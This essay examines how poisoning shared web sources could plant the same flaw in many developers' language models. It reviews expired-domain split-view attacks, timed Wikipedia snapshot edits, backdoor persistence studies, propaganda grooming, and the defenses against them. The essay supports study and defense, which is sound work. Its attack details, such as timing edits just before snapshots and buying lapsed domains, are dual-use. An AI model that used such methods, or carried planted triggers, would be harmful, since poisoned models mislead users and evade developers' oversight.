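# Poisoning of shared web sources as a common weakness in different developers' AI models

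## How one web page can reach many developers' models

AI developers train language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, on trillions of words taken largely from the public web. The chatbots that run on those models search the same web when they answer questions. Competing companies draw on overlapping collections of web pages, so a person who alters those pages might change the behavior of several companies' models at once. Data poisoning means placing text where developers will train a model on it, to change how the model behaves. The poisoner may want the model to favor a product, for instance, or to repeat one government's account of a war.

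Shared sources could create a common-mode flaw, in which one cause produces the same fault in several systems, so having several gives no protection. If a hospital has two standby generators, for example, the second protects the wards when a part wears out in the first. But if both burn diesel from the same tank and water gets into it, both stop, as would a third generator on that tank.

People use AI models as backups for one another in much the same way. A reader who doubts one chatbot's answer asks another company's chatbot the same question and takes agreement as confirmation. This works well against errors peculiar to one model, but not against errors that both models got from the same web page. A page can cause a common-mode flaw only if it reaches both models and has a similar effect in both. It might reach them by two quite different routes.

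### The first route: training

Suppose a gardening site publishes the false claim that a certain slug poison is harmless to dogs. The page's path into a model begins with a crawler, a program that saves web pages and follows their links. Several AI developers run their own crawlers. The best-known public archive of crawled pages comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, which lets anyone download its collection of over 300 billion pages and adds to it regularly. *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the latest crawl captured 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts between October 5 and 18, and that about 830 million of the addresses were new to the archive.

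Common Crawl's crawler saves a page's raw code but does not run the scripts in it. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observed this when it audited the archive for state propaganda in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). If the gardening site loads its articles by script, the archive gets the page without the articles a visitor would see. If the article is in the raw code, the archive keeps the wording it had that day, so the October crawl still holds the mistake even if the site corrects it in November.

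The curation pipeline then turns crawled pages into training text by extracting the text, removing duplicates, and filtering by rules, language and quality. Most developers keep their pipelines private. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published theirs in full in *Olmo 3*, along with the data and the intermediate versions of the models. This makes Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a useful example. The pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, running to the end of 2024. Rule and language filters cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. About 3.15 billion contributed text to the final training mix.

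That is roughly one document in eighty. The gardening page has a better chance of being kept than that, because many of the removed documents were duplicates. Removing exact copies alone eliminated two thirds of the documents that had passed the filters, but this step leaves one copy of each page in the collection. Still, a page's presence in Common Crawl does not prove that it is in a model's training data, as DFRLab cautions about its own findings.

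The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text drawn mostly from the web. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that continuation slightly more probable. It repeats this through as many as 5.9 trillion tokens in the case of Olmo 3. The gardening page only pushes the weights a little toward "harmless" after a question about dogs and slug poison, and the model keeps no separate copy of the page. Other pages on the subject push the weights in other directions. The gardening page is a few hundred words long, about one ten-billionth of the training text.

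Ettinger and colleagues then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, which they call midtraining. High-quality pages from Common Crawl made up 22.5% of this text. The model can therefore train on a page that the quality filter rates highly in both the earlier stage and midtraining. They completed the base model with a final, shorter stage of training on long documents, using 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the size of the model.

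A base model continues text, and it is not yet much of an assistant. Given a question, it may well carry on with more questions. Post-training covers the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, using examples, preferences and rewards. In the Olmo 3 work this happened in three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: the model learns to imitate example answers.
2. Preference tuning: it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other, to produce the better kind.
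3. Reinforcement learning: it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

Training the base model of the larger Olmo 3 took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Post-training uses mostly conversations, worked problems and judgments of answers, so crawled pages contribute little to it directly. However, it can weaken what the model learned from the gardening page during pretraining.

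### The second route: retrieval

The page can also reach a user without entering any model's training data. In retrieval, a chatbot fetches web pages when it answers a question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, when a dog owner asks whether the slug poison is safe, the chatbot's software turns the question into a search, selects some of the results, and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model then bases its answer on all of this text. If the gardening page is among the selected results, the answer may repeat the false statement, perhaps only days after the page went up.

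Developers run nominally separate crawlers for training and search. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training material and OAI-SearchBot for search results. A site's owner can allow one and refuse the other through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. But if the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one capture of the gardening page could supply both routes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides its crawlers similarly. Its documentation, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026) reproduces in part, lists ClaudeBot for content that may go into training and two other bots, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot.

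A chatbot can give the same wrong answer whether it learned from a poisoned page in training or found the page through a web search. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of poisoned training data unless the tester knows whether the chatbot was searching the web at the time.

The routes differ most in what a developer can do afterwards. Once somebody notices the gardening page, a chatbot's operator can stop retrieval from the site by adding it to a blocklist. Each company has to do this for its own product, but none has to change a model. If a model was trained on the page, taking the page off the web or blocking the site from search does not undo the effect, because it is already in the weights and therefore present in every conversation. The effect lasts until the developer retrains the model or corrects it in some other way.

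Training short of a full retrain can reduce the effect of poisoned text even when nobody is targeting it, so DFRLab's stronger view, that a full and very expensive retrain is the only fix, seems overstated. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences between rival companies in the pretraining text of small models, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary, unpoisoned chat and safety examples. Less than half of the planted effect remained, and the larger models kept proportionally less of it than the smallest. The fine-tuning did not remove the effect completely, however, and a developer who wants to target it must first discover that it is there.

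### How far developers' sources overlap

Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the open collection behind Olmo 3, and for all of DCLM and FineWeb, two other open collections of filtered web text. A developer that pretrains on any of the three therefore relies mainly on one organization's crawls.

The 97% describes the pool from which the Olmo team selected text, not the text they trained on. Ettinger and colleagues gave extra weight to code, mathematics and academic papers, so Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens in the final mix. Another 2.6% came from FineMath, a set of mathematical pages taken from Common Crawl, which brings Common Crawl's total share to nearly 79%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

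Much less is public about the models that most people use, and what is public comes largely from European law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that they must use a common template. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026.

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, name Common Crawl as a source of training data, and each reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2, 2026) identifies no other public dataset, but it also lists material from the company's crawler, GPTBot, from partners and from users of its products. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists specialized datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, pages from the company's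 crawler, ClaudeBot, and physical texts that it acquired.

These two disclosures also show how quickly a new page might enter a model. The Olmo team released models late in 2025 with web text that stopped at the end of 2024. OpenAI was still collecting pages for GPT-6 Astra in May 2026 and put the model on the European market on September 3. Anthropic gives July 2026 as the last month of crawling for Claude Opus 5, which came out on July 23. Neither company states how much of its text is this recent, or at which stage of training it used the latest pages.

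A developer that names Common Crawl as a source reveals little about how much of it was used. Under the template, developers name only "large" public datasets, which according to the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), are those that make up more than 3% of all the public data used in a given medium, such as text. OpenAI's entry would be the same whether Common Crawl made up a twentieth of the public text used to train GPT-6 Astra or nearly all of it.

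Google and Meta do not name any outside datasets. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes the company's public datasets only by sector, such as education and government, and refers readers to a list of Google's own crawlers. The search consultant Marie Haynes quotes a document from a US court case against Google, according to which the company pretrains its Gemini models on a "Google Common Corpus", a store of pages that its search crawler had recently visited. Haynes adds that some of Google's training data comes from Common Crawl, though most does not. This is a blogger's reading of legal papers and deserves some caution, but if it is right, a developer that does not name Common Crawl may still use it.

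Meta's sources are probably the most distinctive of the four. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark lists public posts from Facebook and Instagram alongside licensed data and data from Meta's own crawlers. Like Anthropic's physical texts, this kind of material may be missing from the other developers' training data.

Some text also passes from one developer's models into another's training data. Ettinger and colleagues included step-by-step reasoning from Google's Gemini in their midtraining data, and OpenAI acknowledges using third-party models to make some of its synthetic training data. So two developers can share a source that neither crawled.

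Outsiders cannot measure the overlap from these documents. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades the European summaries, had found 39 of them by early August. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, and that no provider listed the specific websites it crawled. The running list in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since grown to 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one. The list now includes the Chinese developers DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, whereas in August the group could find only one Chinese company, MiniMax.

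The missing version numbers matter because developers who use the same Common Crawl release have the same capture of the gardening page, taken on the same day. Developers who run their own crawlers capture the page on different days, and it may have changed in between. A false statement that stays on an open site for a year can reach all of these developers. If it is up only when Common Crawl captures the page, it can reach the developers who use that one release, but developers have not disclosed which releases they use.

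## Four views on whether one campaign could affect every developer

Developers use overlapping sources, so one altered page can reach many models, but researchers disagree about how widely a single campaign could affect them. Some argue that it could plant the same flaw in every developer's models. Others think that none of the cases reported so far involved an altered model. One can also argue that differences between developers would make the effect uneven, or that governments influence models more through their ordinary publishing than anyone does through secret attacks.

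### One campaign could reach every developer

The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders can change the pages and archives that developers train on.
2. Developers train on many of the same pages and archives, so one change can enter several companies' data.
3. A small number of planted documents is enough to change a model, however large the model and its training data.
4. Post-training does not reliably remove the change.

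Much of the earlier research assumed that an attacker could get text into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do it. In split-view poisoning, someone changes what a web address serves after a dataset's maintainers have indexed it, for example by buying an expired domain. In frontrunning poisoning, someone edits a page, such as a Wikipedia article, just before a scheduled snapshot, which keeps the edit even if volunteers soon reverse it. Graf and colleagues added a less certain but much wider route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Carlini and colleagues see no simple defense for a general archive such as Common Crawl, because nobody holds a trusted original of each page and pages change so much for innocent reasons that a change is not a warning sign.

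Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents a poisoner needs hardly changes with model size, and that 250 were enough at every size they tried. Large datasets had seemed reassuring because, if a poisoner had to supply a fixed share of the training text, known as the poison rate, the companies with the most data would be the safest. If the finding holds generally, a poisoner does not have to fit the campaign to each developer, because the same few hundred documents would be enough for a small company and a large one.

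The evidence on post-training comes mainly from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor (a behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger), and it survived post-training on clean data. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the developer's model design, other data or training methods. This assumption helps the argument, because text written without knowledge of one company's methods has a better chance of working on several companies' models. Hu and colleagues credit Souly and colleagues with also showing that backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess realistic post-training.

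DFRLab makes a similar argument about propaganda. Its main concern is LLM grooming, the practice of publishing material in bulk so that language models will absorb or repeat it. It expects the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, to skew models' answers on Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) adds that Wikipedia contributors have cited the network's sites, which lets the network's claims enter a source that many developers share.

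This part of DFRLab's argument is weaker than it looks because the 250-document result it relies on concerns triggers. Few other documents contain the trigger, so the model gets little training to respond to it differently. But a model learning a claim about the war in Ukraine also trains on many other pages about the war, which can counteract that claim. Souly and colleagues caution that they studied a narrow set of backdoors and that other behaviors may need more data. The third premise therefore has much better support for hidden triggers than for beliefs.

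None of these groups has planted one set of pages and then checked whether it affected models from several developers. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already poisoned a dataset by buying domains and found none, so the conclusion is only about what a campaign could do.

### Thin coverage and live search explain the documented cases

In most of the documented cases, chatbots repeated or cited claims from the Pravda network. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) argues that these cases are poor evidence that anyone has altered a model.

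Alyukov and colleagues conclude that a shortage of good sources explains chatbots' references to the network better than grooming does. Popular chatbots search the web, and some topics are data voids, on which so little reliable material exists that whoever publishes on them dominates the results. A chatbot that searches for such a topic has to use what it finds. If grooming had succeeded, references to the network should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions, but the researchers found them almost entirely in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

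On this account, an ordinary user is unlikely to meet the false claims, because the user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail. This view also calls for different remedies, namely more reliable reporting on neglected topics and warnings on searches that return few good sources. Alyukov and colleagues add that alarm can itself do harm, because it can lower trust in accurate news and because propagandists exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. John Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who now makes propaganda in Moscow, has claimed that his websites "infected" about 35% of the world's AI. Alena Radina quotes the claim in a skeptical 2025 commentary for UTS, an Australian university.

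The inference from narrow questions to data voids is open to doubt, because training data also covers some subjects thinly. A planted claim would probably influence a model most where few other pages address the subject, so successful poisoning might also show up mainly in answers to narrow questions. Links to the network's pages are better evidence of live search, but they do not rule out that the model also learned the network's claims in training. As Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix, each chatbot automatically determined whether to search, so the test could not isolate what the models had learned in training.

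Alyukov and colleagues grant that people can also create data voids on purpose. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes false stories that spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up. It attributes some of these cases to stories that reached AI systems incidentally, and others to deliberate grooming. A propagandist who invents an incident and is the only one to write about it has manipulated the chatbots that repeat it, even if no model has changed. Several companies' chatbots could repeat the story at once.

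### Differences between developers blunt or scatter the effect

Nobody seems to have made this argument in full. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, come closest. They argue that private data sources, careful cleaning and several stages of training make poisoning difficult in practice, but they do not compare one company with another. With partial results from other researchers, the argument runs as follows:

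1. Developers crawl at different times and hold material that others lack, so a planted page reaches some of them and misses others.
2. Filters remove most planted text, and developers do not all filter in the same way.
3. Later training on clean data weakens whatever remains, and this training also varies between companies.
4. A flaw that gets through is therefore likely to be weak, and unlikely to be the same in every model.

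Some of the support for doubting that one campaign could affect every developer comes from researchers who take poisoning seriously. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies' crawlers may differ from Common Crawl's, and that another curation pipeline might keep more or less planted text than the one they tested. DFRLab observes that poisoning efforts vary greatly in their success, "often by chance", because the pages have to suit the crawler and then pass the developer's quality controls. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of their co-authors, made the same point to Fortune (2025) but called the evidence preliminary.

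*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary poison rarely spreads when one company trains its model on text generated by another company's model. The poisoner does not choose the questions developers use to generate that text, and few of those questions bring out the planted behavior. The same paper presents an attack designed to spread through generated text, so this protection may not last.

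Scattering and blunting are different kinds of protection. A patient poisoner can counter scattering by using more sites and leaving the text up longer. Differences between filters may not help much. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the curation pipelines it reproduced let through published examples of poison at rates close to those for comparable clean text. These pipelines filter by the surface quality of a page and don't check whether it is correct, so several quite different filters could all accept the same well-written falsehood.

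The evidence is mixed on whether post-training weakens poisoning. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models, while Hu and colleagues found that a planted backdoor worked better in larger models after post-training. The most likely reason is that the two teams planted different things. Ordinary chat examples may well change a model's opinion of a company, but they rarely include a backdoor's trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean examples can teach a model to use tools without correcting the false rule it learned earlier.

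Models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make correlated errors when they forecast events, and lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns of shared security weaknesses for much the same reasons, and also because of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output and may take on its defects. Neither finding concerns planted text, but both are reasons not to assume that models from different companies will fail independently.

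### Institutions' ordinary output matters more than covert attacks

Waight, Yang and colleagues study openly published text in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). Governments that control the media decide much of what people can read in their countries' languages. Crawlers collect this text, and some of it gets into training data. Training on it makes a model's answers more favorable to the government, most clearly in the country's own language. Waight and colleagues conclude that state media control already influences commercial models, and that this gives states and other powerful institutions a further reason to use such control. Their evidence concerns governments, so extending the conclusion to other institutions is a reasonable guess.

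This route depends very little on luck. A newspaper that publishes every day for years will be in almost any crawl, whenever it is made, and its articles read like ordinary news because most of them are ordinary news. Differences between developers offer little protection against text that is so plentiful and stays online for so long.

The claim that this matters more than covert attacks is harder to establish, because Waight and colleagues do not compare the two. They found signs of influence in commercial models. Carlini and colleagues found no attack of the kind they searched for, but that proves little because a competent attacker tries to leave no signs. The comparison also depends on what counts as harm. A slight political slant may affect millions of answers, while a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's program could do serious damage to a few users. Most state media is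 written for people. Unless a government also means to change how models behave, its articles are not data poisoning, although they may have the same effect.

### Where the views agree and what divides them

One person could hold most of these views together. Carlini, Souly, Hu and their colleagues examine what an attacker could do to a model's weights, while Alyukov and colleagues examine what explains the answers of chatbots that search the web. A hidden trigger might be able to reach every developer even if the Pravda network has so far worked mainly through search. Alyukov, Waight and their colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a side that writes most of what exists on a subject can dominate both the search results and the training data.

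The views conflict most over whether differences between developers would prevent one campaign from affecting them all. Both sides can accept that some planted text gets into training data, but they disagree about how much gets in, how long the effect lasts and how similar the resulting flaws would be. DFRLab also disagrees with Alyukov and colleagues about what propaganda has achieved so far. It maintains that propaganda has already compromised training data, although it could not test whether models had absorbed the Pravda network's own articles.

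These disagreements come down to eight questions:

1. Can outsiders still alter the pages and snapshots that many developers use? Some dataset maintainers added protections after Carlini and colleagues warned them.
2. How much planted text survives crawling and filtering? If developers share a filtering tool, text that gets past it once may get past it everywhere.
3. Does a hidden trigger survive post-training in models as large as the ones companies sell?
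4. Do false beliefs and preferences take hold as easily as triggers, when other pages contradict them?
5. How far have state media already shifted the models, and in which languages?
6. When a chatbot repeats propaganda, did it learn the claim in training or find it in a search? If it was a search, did the topic lack good coverage by accident or by design? Businesses that write pages so that AI systems will recommend their products raise the same questions.
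7. Would the same planted text produce the same flaw in different developers' models?
8. Can developers find such a flaw and remove it? If they can, even a flaw that reached every company might not last long, but each company would have to correct its own models.

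## Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

In a study posted in 2023 and published in 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave the first detailed demonstration that an outsider could place material in widely used datasets. They assumed a poisoner with little money, modest skill and no inside knowledge, who can change what some web addresses serve but cannot add addresses to a dataset. They worked from public records, domains they bought and left empty, and a private copy of one dataset, and did not tamper with Wikipedia or any public dataset.

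The two attacks exploit different ways of sharing a dataset. Split-view poisoning works on datasets published as a list of web addresses, where each user downloads whatever those addresses serve at the time. Frontrunning works on datasets published as a snapshot, a finished copy that is the same for everybody.

### Buying addresses that a dataset already lists

Maintainers publish lists of addresses mainly for image datasets. LAION-5B, for instance, consists of five billion image addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies would raise privacy and copyright problems. A list avoids these problems, but only the addresses and captions stay fixed, so somebody who downloads the dataset years later may get different images from the ones the maintainers saw.

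An outsider can cheaply cause such a difference by registering an expired domain. Domain names are in effect rented, so if a photographer stops paying for hers, anyone can register it. Every image address on that domain then leads to the new owner's server, while the dataset still pairs each address with its old caption.

Carlini and colleagues measured how common this was in ten datasets. They looked up every domain from two data centers, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which of these domains a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out those that speculators already held. Finally, they worked out how many images a buyer could control with $1,000 by starting with the domains that offered the most images per dollar. Their results for five of the datasets were:

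| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

By buying expired domains, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for no more than $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and a buyer with $1,000 could already have controlled 0.1% of it that day. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

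An attack on an old list matters only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged about 15 million requests a month. Most web traffic has nothing to do with training data, so they counted a download only when a single IP address met two conditions. It had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and at least half of its requests to their domains had to be for that dataset.

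By this test, Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They give the monitoring period as twelve months in one place and six in another, and their monthly counts fit twelve months better. The true number of downloads may be higher, because the test misses downloads spread over several internet addresses. However, they do not identify the downloaders, so a student's project counts as much as a large company's training run.

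The researchers also tested whether controlling so little of a dataset could change a model. They trained a model to match pictures with captions, using a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each target, about 0.00025% of the dataset. In one test, they tried to make the model mislabel a chosen picture and succeeded for 60% of the targets. In the other, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent and succeeded for about 90%. Each test had only ten targets, so the percentages are rough. The model did not write text, so these results do not carry over directly to chatbots.

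Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already poisoned datasets this way by looking for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, where they had the original images, they found one such domain. A speculator had bought it and was serving an advertisement in place of every picture. In LAION-400M they found none, although about 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one image that had changed. This is decent evidence that nobody had bought expired domains to poison these two datasets by the time of the checks. It is weak evidence about other datasets, or about site owners who change their own images.

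### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

A poisoner can use frontrunning without owning anything. Suppose somebody edits the Wikipedia article on a slug poison to say that it is harmless to dogs. A volunteer will probably reverse the edit soon, and half of all reversals come within about five minutes. But Wikipedia discourages developers from crawling its live pages and offers them regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. If the article is copied before the edit is reversed, the false statement stays in that snapshot permanently.

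A vandal who edits Wikipedia at random times will almost never do so just before a snapshot copies the article. Carlini and colleagues showed that in 2022 a poisoner could predict when that copying would happen. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, started a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs each copied a portion of the articles in numerical order at a nearly constant speed, and the whole job took most of a day. Wikimedia published its progress during the job, and the time of every edit is public. The researchers could therefore use earlier snapshots to estimate when a program would copy a particular article, usually to within about half an hour. They could not observe the exact moment of copying even afterwards, which added roughly another half hour of uncertainty.

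The poisoner has to edit the article before the process copies it, but editing earlier gives volunteers more time to reverse the change. The researchers measured how long reversals took across 18 months of Wikipedia edits. About 32% took more than an hour, so an edit made an hour ahead had a fair chance of surviving until the article was copied.

For each article, Carlini and colleagues estimated the probability that nobody would reverse the edit before the snapshot, and counted it as zero if the edit came too late. When they were unsure of the copying time, they assumed whatever was worse for the poisoner. They then averaged the results over all articles for different lead times. From the best lead time, they concluded that a poisoner could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents in a snapshot if nothing else had stood in the way.

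The researchers acknowledge that Wikipedia's defenses would also have hindered the attack. Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and bans the internet addresses of vandals, and nobody could deface every article within a day without triggering both. The researchers also picked the best lead time with hindsight, though they do not think this matters much. On the other hand, they allowed only one attempt per article, and a poisoner could try again after a reversal.

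The 6.5% is more useful as the average chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. Rate limits and bans make it unrealistic as a forecast for the whole encyclopedia, but they would do much less to stop someone who wants to change a handful of articles. A larger campaign would be harder to carry out. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their backdoors, and at a success rate of 6.5% this would take about 3,800 edits around a single snapshot, which Wikipedia's volunteers would surely notice.

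The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one. Small editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so their copying times are easier to predict. The lowest figures may be misleading, because in editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the researchers could not determine the copying time precisely and assumed the timing least favorable to the poisoner. Bans and rate limits also apply in these editions, and Carlini and colleagues do not expect a rate near 25% in practice.

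The effect of a poisoned Wikipedia article depends on the rest of the training text. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later open dataset. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of Olmo 3's training data. An isolated false statement about slug poison has little effect in a collection that large. But Wikipedia's small share offers less protection against hidden triggers if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their proportion. Training sets for other languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, so the editions that are easiest to poison often have the most influence.

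### Defenses, and who adopted them

The defense against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainers publish a hash for each image along with its address. The downloading program recomputes the hash and discards any image whose hash does not match.

Hashes protect a dataset only if people check their downloads against them. Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but neither came with an official downloader. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each, and only one script per dataset could verify the hashes.

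After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets began to include hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three more datasets were released without hashes in 2023, after the first version of the study.

The reluctance is reasonable, because website owners often resize, crop and recompress their pictures, and each of these edits changes the hash. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. A strict check would therefore shrink the dataset to a third of its original size, and nearly all the images it rejected would be harmless. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional for this reason. Hashes that tolerate small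 changes would keep more images, but a poisoner can design an image to match such a hash.

The conference's reviewers reasonably objected that the study exposed no fundamental flaw, because the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked those checks. The reviewers may be right about the computer science, but the reply matters more to anyone who trains a model on these datasets.

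For frontrunning, the researchers proposed two changes to the snapshot process:

- **Random order.** Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. A poisoner would then have to keep an edit in place for the whole day, while volunteers take about two and a half hours on average to detect vandalism. By the researchers' estimate this would protect 89.5% of articles from a single edit.
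- **Delayed release.** Wikimedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Volunteers reverse about 50% of the edits in question within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot.

Random order has few drawbacks, and the main drawback of the second change is that the snapshot comes out later. Neither helps if volunteers fail to recognize an edit as malicious. Rarely visited articles and language editions with few moderators would also remain more exposed, and a poisoner with many accounts could keep restoring an edit.

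Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the study appeared. The foundation has since changed its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it decided to drop the mid-month run and publish monthly, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. It also released new files, which it recommends as more stable, and deprecated many of the old ones. The stated aims in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* were to guarantee a level of service and retire the old system. Poisoning is not given as a reason, and Wikimedia does not seem to have adopted random order or a review period.

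The new files may still have changed a poisoner's chances of success. Wikimedia produces them from an internal table of page text. Its engineers report on Wikimedia Phabricator that they now update this table hourly and reconcile it daily. The 6.5% estimate does not apply to the new files because it depended on the older process, which copied articles one after another. The change could just as easily help a poisoner as hinder one. For example, if the new process captures the text of all articles at about the same time, a poisoner has only one moment to predict.

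The daily reconciliation catches changes that the system missed, so that the copy is complete. It does not review the edits, so the copy includes vandalism that nobody has reversed yet. The early plan in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* was to publish with a delay of at most two days. That would leave room for a one-day review, but the delay would help only if somebody also applied later corrections to the files.

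The new files come with SHA-256 hashes, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* describes. A developer can use these to confirm that a file arrived exactly as Wikimedia published it, but the hash will still match if the published file contains a well-timed false edit.

In August 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page still offered the old files monthly, but recommended the new ones. Wikimedia's engineers had also said they had no plans to remove the old system's file of current articles. If that system still copies articles in numerical order, the weakness that Carlini and colleagues measured remains, but attackers have one opportunity a month to exploit it instead of two.

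### The official guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*. Its account of both attacks comes from Carlini and colleagues. The agencies call the attacks viable threats that need no particular sophistication. They repeat 6.5% as the most that a poisoner could achieve on Wikipedia, but leave out the point about bans and rate limits.

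Most of the advice follows the study too. The agencies tell maintainers to publish hashes, users to check them, and snapshot publishers to randomize the order or hold back the release until editors have reviewed the changes. They add that maintainers should periodically download their own lists again to look for changes, and should certify that a dataset contained no known malicious material when they published it.

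The agencies offer less help with general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compute a hash from. They suggest trusting information only if it appears on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder for someone with one site but does much less against a publisher that runs hundreds. The agencies say organizations that cannot check the data properly should avoid web-crawled datasets for now. They consider it impractical to prescribe exact filtering methods for developers of large models and ask these developers only for best efforts.

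The guidance is advisory and mainly for organizations that use AI, such as defense contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. NSA and its partners suggest combining several distinct models and following the consensus, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This is a reasonable defense if the models learned from different data, but the guidance should be more cautious about it. If most of the models learned from the same poisoned snapshot, the consensus could be wrong.

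### Which attack reaches every developer

Of the two attacks, only frontrunning is truly common-mode, because everyone who downloads a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot gets the same false article, whether they do so the next day or three years later. Correcting the live page does not correct the copies. Developers' tools encourage this kind of sharing. For example, an NVIDIA data-preparation program automatically downloads the official Wikipedia snapshot for a given date, so two companies that choose the same date start from identical text.

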